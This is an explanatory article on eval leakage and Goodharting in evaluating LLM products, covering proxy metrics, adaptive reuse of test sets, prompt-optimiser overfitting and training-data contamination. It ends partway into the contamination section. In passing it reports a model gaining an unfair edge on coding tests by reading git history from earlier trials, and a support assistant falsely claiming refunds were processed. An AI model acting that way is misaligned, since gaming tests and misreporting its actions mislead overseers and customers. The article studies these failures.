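# Eval Leakage and Goodharting a Single Metric in LLM Product Evaluation

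## What an evaluation score stands for and how it can mislead

Product evaluation means scoring a whole system built on a large language model (LLM) to decide whether a new version is good enough to release. The system includes the model, its prompt, the documents it retrieves and the tools it can call. Teams score versions on test cases before release and on live metrics afterwards, and they tend to ship the version that scores higher. This works as long as the score tracks the quality users would notice. It stops working if information about the test has reached the system or the people tuning it, which is called eval leakage. The same happens if a team has optimised the score until it no longer tracks what users need, which is called Goodharting, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

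### One change, from idea to release

Suppose an online shop's support assistant gives vague answers, so an engineer adds a line to the prompt (the standing instructions that the model reads before every conversation) telling it to end each reply with a concrete next step. Whether this makes the assistant better depends on what "better" means, which many teams have never written down. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) shows how to define it for a support chatbot. A reply is "helpful" if it arrives within five seconds, gives the customer something to do, and avoids jargon. The chatbot is "accurate" if the retrieved documents support its claims, its figures match the source, and it refuses to answer where the sources fall short.

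The team then runs the old and new versions on its eval set, the fixed collection of test cases it uses to score every version. The set can be small at first. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures. The harness, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around the model, should be roughly the one customers will use. Each case needs several runs because the model's answers vary between runs. An assistant that handles a given refund correctly 75% of the time will get it right in three consecutive runs only about 42% of the time.

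In Anthropic's worked example of grading, a frustrated customer wants a refund. Code checks that the ticket is closed, that the assistant verified the customer's identity, that the refund stayed within a limit of 100 and that the database holds a processed refund. The database check is needed because an assistant can say it has sent the money when it hasn't. A model judge, a second language model given written criteria, grades what code cannot, such as whether the assistant showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and followed the shop's policy. People read a sample, mostly to find out whether the model judge can be trusted. Code is cheap and repeatable, but it fails good answers that nobody anticipated. A model judge can handle free text, though its verdicts vary between runs. Human grading remains the standard for checking the other two, but it costs too much to use on every change.

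A harmless-looking line in a prompt can do damage that shows up only in such a run. Commey added generic rules to the user prompt of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. Before the change, the model answered from its sources with proper citations in 26 of 30 cases, and afterward it did so in only 9. The 30 cases were expanded from a handful of hand-written ones, so they can't be used to estimate the failure rate on real traffic, but a drop that large is reason enough to hold a release.

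If the new prompt passes the eval, the team tries it on customers. An A/B test assigns live users at random to the old or the new version and compares what they do. Intercom's *Announcing Evals and Releases* describes this sequence for Fin, the software company's support assistant. The team runs an eval on the change, fixes what fails, then compares the versions on resolution rate, escalations to a human and customer satisfaction, with the option to roll back. Live tests are slow, and most don't show that the new version is better. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that only about 12% of the company's tests end in a shipped improvement, which is why it runs offline evals first, as a filter.

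Teams rarely base the decision on one number. They usually choose a main metric and several guardrail metrics, which must not worsen even if the main metric improves. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a new model that displayed suggestions 10.82% sooner than the old system, which was one of the aims. But users dismissed 12.24% more suggestions, and the amount of accepted code still in place after thirty seconds fell by 13.27%. Microsoft deployed the model only after changing the editor software around it, which removed the rise in dismissals and left no significant loss of retained code.

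Offline guardrails can stop a release too. Fin's *why not just ship it* describes a version of the assistant that received more context about each conversation. It began to behave like a human support agent and promised things it could not do, such as telling customers it had already processed their refund. A model judge detected the increase in false statements, and the team spent about two months on further prompt changes before shipping.

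The Copilot team compared offline scores with live results for 20 candidate versions, and none of the correlations it displayed stayed significant after correction for the number of comparisons. With at most ten experiments in each phase of the project, only a very strong relationship would have shown up, so this is weak evidence that no relationship exists. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) uses more data, from an assistant at Meta. It starts with a classifier that predicts whether a user will come back within six hours. On 113 comparisons from eight A/B tests, the classifier's raw score predicted the wrong direction 31 times. Its F1 score, which combines the share of predictions that were right with the share of real effects it caught, was 34.3%. Before the eight tests ran, the researchers had fitted and frozen a calibration step that converts such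 scores into expected live effects. With that step, the F1 score was 81.1% and no prediction was in the wrong direction. These results suggest that an offline score can be much more useful once it has been checked against live outcomes.

### Three routes for a leak

Eval leakage occurs when information about the test cases or their answers reaches the system or the people tuning it. This can happen in three ways.

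Leakage through training data is the best-known kind and is called contamination. If the shop fine-tunes its model on last year's support tickets and also draws its eval set from them, the model may be tested on conversations it was trained on. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) notes in its review of the problem that paraphrased or translated test items can pass the standard filters and still inflate scores, and that audits of popular question-answering benchmarks have found leakage levels from 1% to 45%.

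A leak can also happen while the evaluation is running. Anthropic found that its model Claude had gained an unfair advantage on some internal coding tasks by examining the git history, the log of file changes, from previous trials. Similarly, if a team tests a support assistant on an old ticket while its search tool is connected to the live ticket system, the assistant can find the closed ticket and read the human agent's solution.

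The last way test information leaks is through the people developing the product. An engineer reads the cases that failed, adds a sentence to the prompt to handle them, and runs the test set again. The prompt now contains information about those particular cases, even though no test item entered the training data and the assistant looked nothing up. The same thing happens less visibly when a team tries forty prompts and keeps the one with the best score, since the best of many scores is partly luck.

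### Targets and proxies

Even if an evaluation has no leaks, its score may not reflect the target, which is the quality a team cares about. Here, the target is that customers get their problems solved. The team can't read this directly from a log, so it uses a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for the target. OpenAI gives the usual reason for using a proxy, which is that measuring goals such as helpfulness or factual accuracy takes a lot of work because people have to check each answer carefully.

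Fin's main metric, resolutions, can count a failure as a success. According to Fin's *Reporting metrics & attributes*, a resolution is "confirmed" when the customer answers with something like "Ok thanks", and "assumed" when the customer neither asks for a person nor replies negatively after the last answer. Assumed resolutions therefore include both customers who got what they needed and customers who gave up and phoned. Intercom's "deflection rate" is looser and includes people who left after reacting badly to the answer. How a resolution is defined affects what Intercom charges, since its *Was that helpful?* puts the price of each resolution at $0.99.

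The resolution rate is still a reasonable metric, since it probably rises and falls with the help customers get across ordinary versions of an assistant. Goodharting means optimising a proxy metric until it stops tracking the target, so the problem comes from how hard a team optimises the rate.

Leakage and Goodharting both produce a score that is too good, but different checks expose them. Suppose the new prompt scores 92% on the eval set. If it scores 81% on fresh tickets of the same kind with the same judge, the team should suspect a leak, or luck. A better metric won't fix a leak, because the system has already seen the cases. If the prompt scores 92% on the fresh tickets too, but more customers come back the next day with the same complaint, the cases are fine but the metric no longer tracks the target, and adding new cases won't fix that.

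In practice, eval leakage and Goodharting reinforce each other. An engineer who reads failed cases together with the judge's comments learns which questions will come up and which phrases raise the judge's scores, and a prompt written with that knowledge scores higher for both reasons. Testing on fresh cases then removes only part of the inflation, because the phrasing still raises the scores. The two problems are worth distinguishing because their remedies differ, although *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) defensibly treats overfitting, where a system fits its particular data too closely, as an instance of Goodhart's law.

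### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ..." Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits the social scientist Donald Campbell with noticing first, and independently, that people corrupt a quantitative indicator more when it carries more weight in social decisions. The popular wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, traces it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about examinations in British universities.

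As a slogan, Goodhart's law is too blunt to act on because it doesn't specify how the measure fails. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They describe four mechanisms, and concede that these do not match what Goodhart or Campbell originally discussed.

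In the **regressional** form of Goodhart's law, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for error in that score. When the support team ships its highest-scoring prompt, that prompt is probably better than the others, but luck probably also raised its score, for example because its phrasing happens to suit the judge. Manheim and Garrabrant model the metric as the goal plus normally distributed noise, which lets a team estimate how much of a measured gain is real.

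Let $g$ be the true gain in quality of a new version over the old one, and let the measured gain be $m = g + e$, where the error $e$ is independent of $g$. Assume that over all the changes a team tries, $g$ and $e$ are both normal with mean zero. For variables of this kind, the expected value of $g$ given $m$ is a straight line through the origin with slope $\mathrm{cov}(g,m)/\mathrm{var}(m)$. Because $g$ and $e$ are independent, $\mathrm{cov}(g,m) = \mathrm{var}(g)$ and $\mathrm{var}(m) = \mathrm{var}(g) + \mathrm{var}(e)$. Hence

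$$E[g \mid m] = m \cdot \frac{\mathrm{var}(g)}{\mathrm{var}(g) + \mathrm{var}(e)}$$

With equal variances, half of an observed gain is real on average. (If the typical change does some good or some harm, the estimate shrinks towards that average instead of towards zero.)

The share of a measured gain that is real depends heavily on the size of the test. In an invented but realistic example, true gains have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the assistant passes about 80% of cases. If the team scores each version on a separate set of 200 cases, the difference between two scores has a standard error of 4 points. The expected real share of a measured gain is then 4/(4 + 16), or one fifth, so a measured improvement of 5 points corresponds to a true gain of about 1 point. With 20,000 conversations on each side of an A/B test, the standard error drops to 0.4 points and the real share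 rises to about 96%.

That last figure is too favorable because it counts only sampling error. The error $e$ also includes the gap between the metric and the target, which arises, for example, when customers leave without complaining and without getting help. Sampling more conversations does not shrink this gap.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of rational agents, calls the regressional effect the easiest of the four to beat, since one can use Bayes' rule to discount the score, as the formula does. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the effect cannot be avoided. Both are right, because a team with some idea of the two variances can correct its estimate but can't recover the better version that a perfect metric would have picked. The error is at least mild, because with normally distributed noise a higher score still means higher expected quality.

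That reassurance depends largely on the discrepancy being normally distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* starts from the same model, in which the metric equals the goal plus a discrepancy, and varies the discrepancy's distribution. Normal discrepancies give only a very weak Goodhart effect. But if the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous errors are rare but not negligible, the metric and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. A judge could produce this pattern if some odd turn of phrase earns full marks whatever the answer says, because the highest scores will then come from prompts that happen to elicit the phrase.

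In the **extremal** case, selection can push a system outside the range in which anyone observed the proxy to work. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low above its design limit. For the shop, suppose that 20% to 40% of customers have always asked for a human, mostly after a bad answer, so versions with fewer requests really were better. The team then picks a version with a request rate of 2%. One way to get a rate that low is to hide from customers that a human is available. The team has no evidence that fewer requests still mean a better assistant at 2%. Discounting the gain by a fixed fraction would not help, because the new version may actually be worse.

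In the **causal** form of Goodharting, a proxy and a target move together but the proxy doesn't bring the target about, so a team that acts on the proxy directly doesn't improve the target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a learned grader may reward length, and selecting answers by its scores then yields longer answers that are no better. The Experimentation Edge, a podcast about A/B testing, reports that Fin's team artificially slowed down its support assistant and positive feedback went up, probably because a short wait gives the impression of real work. The delay may be a real improvement if the target is a pleasant experience, but it doesn't help solve the customer's problem, so if that is the target, the feedback score has become a slightly worse guide to it.

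In **adversarial** Goodharting, someone else responds to the metric in pursuit of their own aims. Intercom computes Fin's resolution rate over the conversations that Fin had a chance to resolve, excluding topics that the customer company has told Fin to hand over to a person. Suppose a support manager's bonus depends on that rate, and Fin resolves 600 of 1,000 conversations, or 60%. The manager then sends the 200 hardest, of which Fin was resolving 20, straight to staff. Fin now resolves 580 of 800, so the rate rises to 72.5% even though Fin resolves 20 fewer conversations. Intercom also reports an "automation rate", which divides by all conversations, and this falls from 60% to 58%. The other party can also be a model. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left adversarial effects out of its results on the grounds that the models involved were not capable enough to manipulate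 a proxy, but warned that later models might be.

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) argue in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that the four categories are only candidate explanations until someone has evidence of the mechanism. For example, if the team had shipped the version of Fin that made false refund promises and the resolution rate had risen, there would have been at least two possible explanations. The failure might have been extremal, with the extra context taking the model into conversations unlike any on which the metric had been checked. Or it might have been causal, with customers writing "Ok thanks" and leaving because the assistant had told them their money was on its way. The team could check for the causal mechanism by reading the newly resolved conversations and counting how many contained a promise that the assistant could not keep.

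## Choosing among versions on one test set (from 2015)

A test set can leak through its scores. If the shop's engineer adds a line to the prompt and the pass rate rises from 80% to 82%, she keeps the line. On 200 different tickets, the rate might have fallen, and she would have deleted the line. Each decision carries a little information about these tickets into the next version. After fifty decisions, the prompt may suit the eval set better than it suits the shop's customers.

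The usual precaution is to divide the test cases into three sets. The team reads a development set to find and fix faults, compares versions on a selection set, and keeps a sealed set that it scores rarely and never uses for tuning. Many small teams have only one set and use it for all three purposes.

### How much luck a choice adds

If a version's true pass rate is 80%, its score on an eval set of 200 cases has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 200}$, or 2.8 percentage points. Suppose the team writes 20 equally good versions and picks the one with the highest score. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the winner will score about 85.3%, or 5.3 points too high. On new tickets, it will do no better than the other 19.

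Versions of one prompt rarely have independent errors, because they tend to fail on the same tickets. If the eval set happens to contain too many easy tickets, all the scores rise together and the winner doesn't change. Only the part of the error that differs between versions inflates the winner's score. That part has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard error of one score and $\rho$ is the correlation between scores. At a correlation of 0.5, this is 2.0 points, and the best of 20 versions scores about 3.7 points too high.

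| Equally good versions compared | Winner's excess, independent errors | Winner's excess, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 points | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 3.3 points | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 5.3 points | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 7.1 points | 5.0 points |

If some versions really are better, part of the winner's lead is real and the excess is smaller. The excess grows slowly with the number of versions, roughly as $\sqrt{2 \ln k}$ for $k$ of them, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. On 10,000 cases the best of 20 would score only about 0.75 points too high. (A lab that privately tests many variants on a public leaderboard and publishes the best one benefits from the same arithmetic.)

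The table assumes that the team writes all its versions before seeing any scores. If it instead builds each version on the scores of the previous ones, its final score can be much more inflated. Blum and Hardt (2015) showed this in *The Ladder* with an attack on competition leaderboards. The attacker submits random answers to a set of yes/no questions, keeps every submission that scores at least 50%, and combines the kept submissions by majority vote. On average, the kept submissions agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these advantages. With $k$ submissions and $n$ questions, the false gain grows as $\sqrt{k/n}$, whereas picking the best single submission gains only about $\sqrt{\ln k / n}$. For 200 questions and 100 random submissions, the best single submission scores about 59% and the majority vote about 65%, though both would get 50% on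 new questions.

A prompt engineer does something similar, with better intentions, when they test twenty extra lines one at a time and combine all the ones that raised the score into one prompt.

*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, *Science*, August 2015) produced the effect with an ordinary data analysis routine. The experiment used 20,000 records, each with 10,000 attributes and a yes/no label, all randomly generated. Half the records formed a training set and half a holdout, which is data set aside to check results. A simulated analyst picked the attributes that correlated most strongly with the label in the training set, dropped any whose correlation did not also appear in the holdout, and combined the rest into a classifier. No classifier could truly beat 50% on this data, but with 500 attributes selected, this one scored over 63% on the holdout because the analyst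 had used the same records to choose the attributes and to grade the result.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

The *Science* paper's remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, an overview of the same work, set out the steps:

1. The analyst works freely on the training set and then submits a quantity to check, such as the accuracy of a new classifier.
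2. The algorithm computes that quantity on both sets and compares the difference with a threshold, for example 4 percentage points, plus some random noise.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, the algorithm returns the training-set value. The analyst learns that the result holds up and nothing more.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, the algorithm returns the holdout value with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, it stops answering.

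The noise makes the answers differentially private, which means that changing any single record barely changes the probability of any answer. An analyst who can learn almost nothing about individual records can't fit a classifier to them. The number of checks can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of results that fail the check grows no faster than roughly the square of that size. On the noise data, Thresholdout stopped the classifier from overfitting. In a second experiment, where 20 of the attributes carried information about the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

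The proof requires far more data than a product team has. If the shop wants 20 answers that are all within 5 points of the truth, with 95% confidence, it would need about 2,400 holdout cases, even with the smallest budget and the formula's unspecified constant set to 1. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their own experiments than the proof requires, and write that they did not intend the proof's values for direct use.

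Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, is simpler and suits choosing among versions, because it reports only the best score so far. If a new version's score beats the current best by more than a fixed step, the algorithm rounds the score to a multiple of the step and reports it as the new best. Otherwise it repeats the old best, so the team can't tell whether the version came close or failed badly. With a step of 5 points, the reported score can rise at most about 20 times between 0% and 100%, however many versions the team submits. That limits how much anyone can learn about the test cases.

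A good step size is hard to guess in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a variant that sets it from the data. It compares the new version with the current best case by case, takes the standard deviation $s$ of the differences, and requires an improvement of more than $s/\sqrt{n}$. Suppose a new prompt fixes 14 of the shop's 200 cases and breaks 6, a net gain of 4 points. The required margin is 2.2 points, so the reported score goes up. If the prompt fixes 12 and breaks 8, it gains only 2 points and the reported score stays the same. The margin is this small only because the comparison is case by case; treating the two scores as independent samples would give a standard error of 4 points.

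One standard error is a lenient threshold, equivalent to a significance level of about 15%. Blum and Hardt call their use of the test heuristic, since its assumptions fail once earlier scores have influenced the new version. The Ladder still worked against their own attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels. Ordinary scores quickly became badly inflated, while the Ladder's error stayed within what luck alone would produce among the same number of random submissions.

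The Ladder guarantees very little on small test sets. Its worst-case error is on the order of $(\ln(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, which is about 35 percentage points for 20 versions and 200 cases if the constant is 1. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) also reports a weakness in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting when the sample is small. A team with 200 cases can still ignore gains smaller than the noise, but it has no proof that its scores are safe from overfitting.

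### Why reuse did less harm than feared

By the late 2010s, researchers had compared image classifiers on the same few test sets for almost ten years, often tuning directly on them. To measure the effect, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two of the most popular benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected photographs from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and scored existing models on 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

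Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. Random sampling error could not explain this, since it accounts for only about one point either way on 10,000 images. The remaining possible explanations were that years of tuning had inflated the old scores or that the new images were harder.

The most recent models lost the least accuracy on the new tests. If tuning were to blame, they should have lost the most, because their designers had the longest history of scores to build on. On ImageNet, AlexNet, an early model, fell by 12.5 points, from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the best model fell by 10.7, from 82.9% to 72.2%. Across all models, the ranking hardly changed, and one extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test.

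The evidence that the new images were harder is fairly direct. For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues had paid workers to pick out the images that showed a given object, so they knew what share of workers had picked each image. They then built three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled images. On the set that best matched the original's pick rates, average accuracy was 11.8 points below the old benchmark. On a set with a stricter minimum pick rate, the drop was 3.2 points, and on the images that workers picked most often, accuracy was 2.1 points above the old benchmark. Changing the pick rates, which most people would regard as a detail of data cleaning, moved scores by 14 points. The experiment can't rule out that tuning inflated every model's score by the same amount, because that would not change the ranking or the slope.

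Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why reusing the test set so often did little harm. Researchers may have unintentionally followed the Ladder's rule by building only on results that clearly beat the previous best. The models may also have been so similar that there were few distinct candidates to choose from. Many of the CIFAR-10 models did make the same mistakes, but the data give little reason to prefer either explanation.

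Competitions on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning contests, give a cleaner test. Kaggle splits each test set in advance, shows teams their scores on the public part during the contest, and decides the final ranking on the private part. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that Roelofs and colleagues studied these contests in 2019 and found public scores to be a remarkably good guide to the private ranking. Blum and Hardt had seen the same in a single contest on photo quality, with 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams. Its public scores were hardly inflated, and recomputing the rankings with the Ladder changed little.

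*Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes an exception from a contest to detect the Higgs boson in physics data, which had close to 2,000 participants. One team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it finished first on the public leaderboard but eighth on the private one. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) plots several more contests in which the two scores diverged, but some were chosen for having the largest gaps, so they don't show how common the problem is.

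The results from ImageNet and Kaggle are reassuring for large test sets, but less so for a product team with 200 cases. By the arithmetic above, the same amount of selection inflates a score about seven times as much on 200 cases as on 10,000. Well-known tests can be small too. By 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest in abstract reasoning, had reported about 10,000 scores on one private set of 100 tasks and acknowledged the risk of overfitting, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). If those scores had come from independent entries, each with a true pass rate of 50%, the best score would have been about 19 points too high. Real entries resemble one another, so the actual inflation must be smaller.

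Product teams also compare versions whose scores are much closer together than those of the ImageNet models, which ranged from about 21% to 83% accuracy. A ranking across that wide a range is easy to preserve, but it was less stable near the top. The model that ranked first on the old images came third on the new ones, and the model that ranked fourth, 0.4 points behind, came first. In the photo contest, only two of the nine runners-up differed significantly from the leader on the private data, after correction for the number of comparisons. A difference of a couple of points between two prompts may likewise not be significant.

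### Prompts and harnesses

An engineer can write test cases into a prompt, which is harder with an image classifier. Suppose the assistant fails a ticket about a blue kettle that arrived without its lid. The engineer could add "If part of an order is missing, offer to send the part", which would help many customers. Or she could add "If a customer's blue kettle has no lid, offer a new lid", which would fix this ticket but help almost no other customers. On a test set of 200 cases, either line raises the score by half a percentage point. Ten lines of the second kind raise it by 5 points but barely improve the product.

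*TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how prompts deteriorate in this way when a language model repeatedly rewrites them in response to failures. The prompts grow longer and fill up with narrow rules. In an object-counting task, a broad rule is to list every item before giving the total, and a narrow one is to count tomatoes as vegetables. The paper defines a prompt's inefficiency as its length in tokens multiplied by $1 - \bar{s}$, where $\bar{s}$ is the average share of inputs to which its rules apply. The paper's method filters out narrow corrections and discourages rewrites that make the prompt longer or narrower. On inputs that differed from the training cases, it beat an established optimiser, TextGrad, by up to 11.8 points.

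Test cases can also leak through few-shot examples, the sample questions and good answers that a team puts in the prompt to show the model how to respond. If the shop's engineer takes ten of them from the eval set, the prompt contains the answers to ten test questions. With an 80% pass rate, the assistant would have passed about eight of them anyway, so its score on 200 cases rises by only about one point. On an eval set of 30 cases, the same ten examples would raise the score to almost 87%. Near-duplicates of the ten, such as other tickets about the same outage, can raise it further. The team can avoid most of this leakage by taking its examples from the development set.

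Automatic prompt optimisers can do both kinds of damage faster than a person. One language model answers the cases, a second reads the failures and rewrites the prompt, and the loop repeats until the budget runs out. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) reports a small diagnostic that suggests how far a score can rise if the optimiser reads the test. The task was to decide whether a statement counts as hearsay under US law. When the 64 test questions were hidden from the optimiser, accuracy rose from 68.8% to 73.4%. When the optimiser could read those questions and their answers, accuracy rose to 95.3%. This was a single run with an early version of their tool, but a difference of 14 questions out of 64 is too large to be explained by noise.

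Most teams know not to do that. More often, the optimiser has no access to the sealed cases, as in Mitra and Mahmud's main study from October 2026. They used GPT-5 to rewrite prompts for two smaller models on five benchmarks, over at most three rounds. GPT-5 was given a development set and, from the second round, also a validation set. In most runs, the final prompt was chosen on the validation set. Across the 17 runs that returned an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 points on the held-out test, so about two thirds of the validation gain carried over. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, the gains were nearly equal, at 2.9 and 2.6 points. On the other four benchmarks, they averaged 15.0 and 8.9 points.

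The validation sets held only about 14 to 32 cases, so luck could affect the scores a lot. In one hearsay run, accuracy rose from 76% to 96% on 25 validation cases, but only from 71.4% to 73.5% on 49 test cases. The new prompt fixed seven test cases and broke six, for a net gain of one. Because the optimiser had also read the validation cases, Mitra and Mahmud can't separate the effect of lucky selection from that of rules that fit those cases too closely.

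Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, come closer to separating them. Their agent searches a fixed collection of documents and writes a report with citations. Model judges help grade each report from 0 to 1, mostly on citation quality, and a wrong answer scores zero. The researchers grouped the tasks by source article and put each group in only one set, so the training set (24 tasks), validation set (24) and test set (500) shared no topics.

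The optimiser produced six new candidates, and the best raised the validation score by 0.202, from 0.672 to 0.874. On the 500 held-out tasks, the same two prompts scored 0.702 and 0.781, a gain of 0.079 (95% confidence interval 0.051 to 0.107). A team that looked only at validation would have overstated the improvement by a factor of about 2.6. Two further runs with different random seeds also produced real gains on the held-out tasks, and the average gain across all three runs was 0.107.

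An answer key, listing training questions with their exact answers and sources, made up 52% of the words in one winning prompt and 39% in the other. The key could hardly explain their gains on validation, which shared no topics with training. It didn't help even on the training questions, where the optimised prompts beat the originals by 0.090, about the same as on unseen topics, and the share of correct answers stayed at 92%. The hearsay model had far more to gain from seeing the answers, because it initially got almost a third of its questions wrong.

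Lumer and colleagues conclude that the gap came from selecting on a small sample with a noisy judge. Their figures support this. The change in score varied between held-out tasks with a standard deviation of about 0.32, so an average over 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065. The gap of 0.123 between the two gains is a little under two standard errors, which is unsurprising when the luckiest of several candidates is selected. The gap was 0.160 and 0.034 in the other two runs, and that much variation also looks more like luck than a stable effect of memorising.

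Given how many prompts are possible, it may seem surprising that tuning on a few dozen cases works at all. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, explain it with a bound from learning theory. Let $P(\text{prompt})$ be the probability that a language model assigns to the text of the prompt, fixed without looking at the $m$ cases used for tuning. Then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

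$$\text{true error} \le \text{error on the tuning cases} + \sqrt{\frac{-\ln P(\text{prompt}) + \ln(m/\delta)}{2m}}$$

The term $-\ln P(\text{prompt})$ has the same role as $\ln k$ in the best-of-$k$ calculation. There are relatively few short, natural prompts, so choosing one is like choosing from a short list, while choosing a long prompt full of special cases is like choosing from an enormous list.

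They tested this on detecting hate speech, using a sharper form of the bound. Optimising for accuracy alone produced a long, elaborate question with an error rate of 8.7% on the tuning cases and 14.1% on the test. The plain hand-written question they started with had a test error of 14.5%, so nearly all of the apparent improvement was false. Minimising the bound instead produced "Is this hate speech?", with an error rate of 13.1% on the tuning cases and 11.2% on the test. The bound guaranteed only an error below 47%, so its practical value here was as a reason to prefer short prompts.

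Teams also have to decide how much detail about the results to give the optimiser. Less detail reduces leakage but also gives the optimiser less to learn from. When Lumer and colleagues replaced their judges' separate comments on each aspect of a citation with one overall number, the held-out gain fell from 0.075 to −0.021, though they had only two runs of each kind. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a sensible compromise, giving the optimiser full records for the training cases but only the overall accuracy on the validation set. The optimiser can also return a prompt other than the one with the highest validation score, and where validation data were scarce, its own choice sometimes did better on the test.

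The rest of the harness can overfit too. LangChain, a company that sells tools for building agents, uses a program to rewrite its agents' instructions, tools and tool descriptions to improve their scores on an eval set. Trivedy (2026), in *Better Harness*, reports that this process tends to overfit to the visible tasks, even when instructed not to. LangChain therefore sorts its cases by the behaviour they test, holds some back in every category, and has people review the changes. The reviewers often find instructions that fit only the visible cases. In Trivedy's experience, these instructions usually waste tokens but do no harm on other cases, which matches what Lumer and colleagues found about their answer key.

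### Detecting an inflated score

The most direct check is to score the chosen version on the sealed set and compare that with its score on the test set. This takes more cases than people expect. In the example of 20 equally good versions, the winner's test score is 5.3 points too high on average, but with 200 sealed cases the measured gap between the two scores has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so it could easily come out at 2 points or 8. With 800 sealed cases, the standard error falls to about 2.1 points.

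The team should compare gains on the two sets, not raw scores, because one set may be harder than the other, as the rebuilt ImageNet was. In one of Mitra and Mahmud's runs, the original prompt scored 57.1% on validation and 42.9% on the test. Someone comparing only those scores would have inferred a 14-point leak, although the prompt had not yet been optimised. The optimised prompt then gained 14.3 points on validation and 23.8 on the test, so there was no sign of inflation. If the team responds to a bad result by revising the prompt until the sealed score improves, the sealed set has become another selection set, and the team needs a new sealed set.

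How the team divides its cases determines which faults this comparison can find. If the shop splits its tickets at random, complaints about the same faulty kettle end up on both sides. A rule about that kettle then raises the sealed score as well, and the gap stays small. Assigning whole topics or whole customers to one side prevents this. Lumer and colleagues measured the difference by writing new questions about the training topics. The optimised prompts gained 0.112 on these questions and 0.079 on unseen topics. They attribute the extra gain to general citation habits that carry over to related questions, because the topics in the answer key gained less than the others. Grouping reduces the independent evidence, so a team that tests on 500 tickets from 12 customers should treat the result more like a sample of 12.

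A text search can find test cases copied into the prompt. Mitra and Mahmud lowercased each final prompt, split it into overlapping eight-word sequences, and searched the benchmark files for them. Sixteen of the 19 prompts had no match, and the other three matched only on a stock mathematical phrase or a pattern of true/false answer options. The search takes seconds, and a team should run it on its few-shot examples and tool descriptions as well as its instructions. But it finds only exact copies. It would miss the rule about the blue kettle if the wording differed from the ticket's, and it would miss a case retold with the names changed. Mitra and Mahmud instructed their optimiser not to reuse any case it had seen, even in disguise, but they had no automatic way to check that it complied.

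Someone therefore has to read the prompt. If a passage seems to come from a particular case, the team can delete it and score the prompt again on new cases. Lumer and colleagues did this with their answer key. On 100 held-out tasks, the full prompts scored 0.767 and the trimmed ones 0.731, with a confidence interval of −0.021 to 0.096 for the difference. The test was too small to show whether the deleted half had contributed anything.

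## Test items in the training data (from 2020)

A product team can search a prompt for copied test cases in a few seconds, but it usually can't see any of the trillions of words the model was trained on. If those words included the team's test cases, even cases from a sealed set, the model may pass by reproducing memorized answers.

### How test items get in

Public test sets often reach models through web crawls. Someone publishes a benchmark, other people copy its questions into papers, blog posts and code repositories, and a crawler collects those pages. By June 2024, the *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024) had gathered 566 reports from 23 contributors, each estimating how much of a test set had ended up in a particular corpus or model. A private eval set can leak the same way if its cases come from a public source. If the shop takes its test questions from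 its customer forum, the accepted answers are on the web too.

Benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified ask a model to fix real bugs in public code repositories, and later versions of those repositories contain the fixes.

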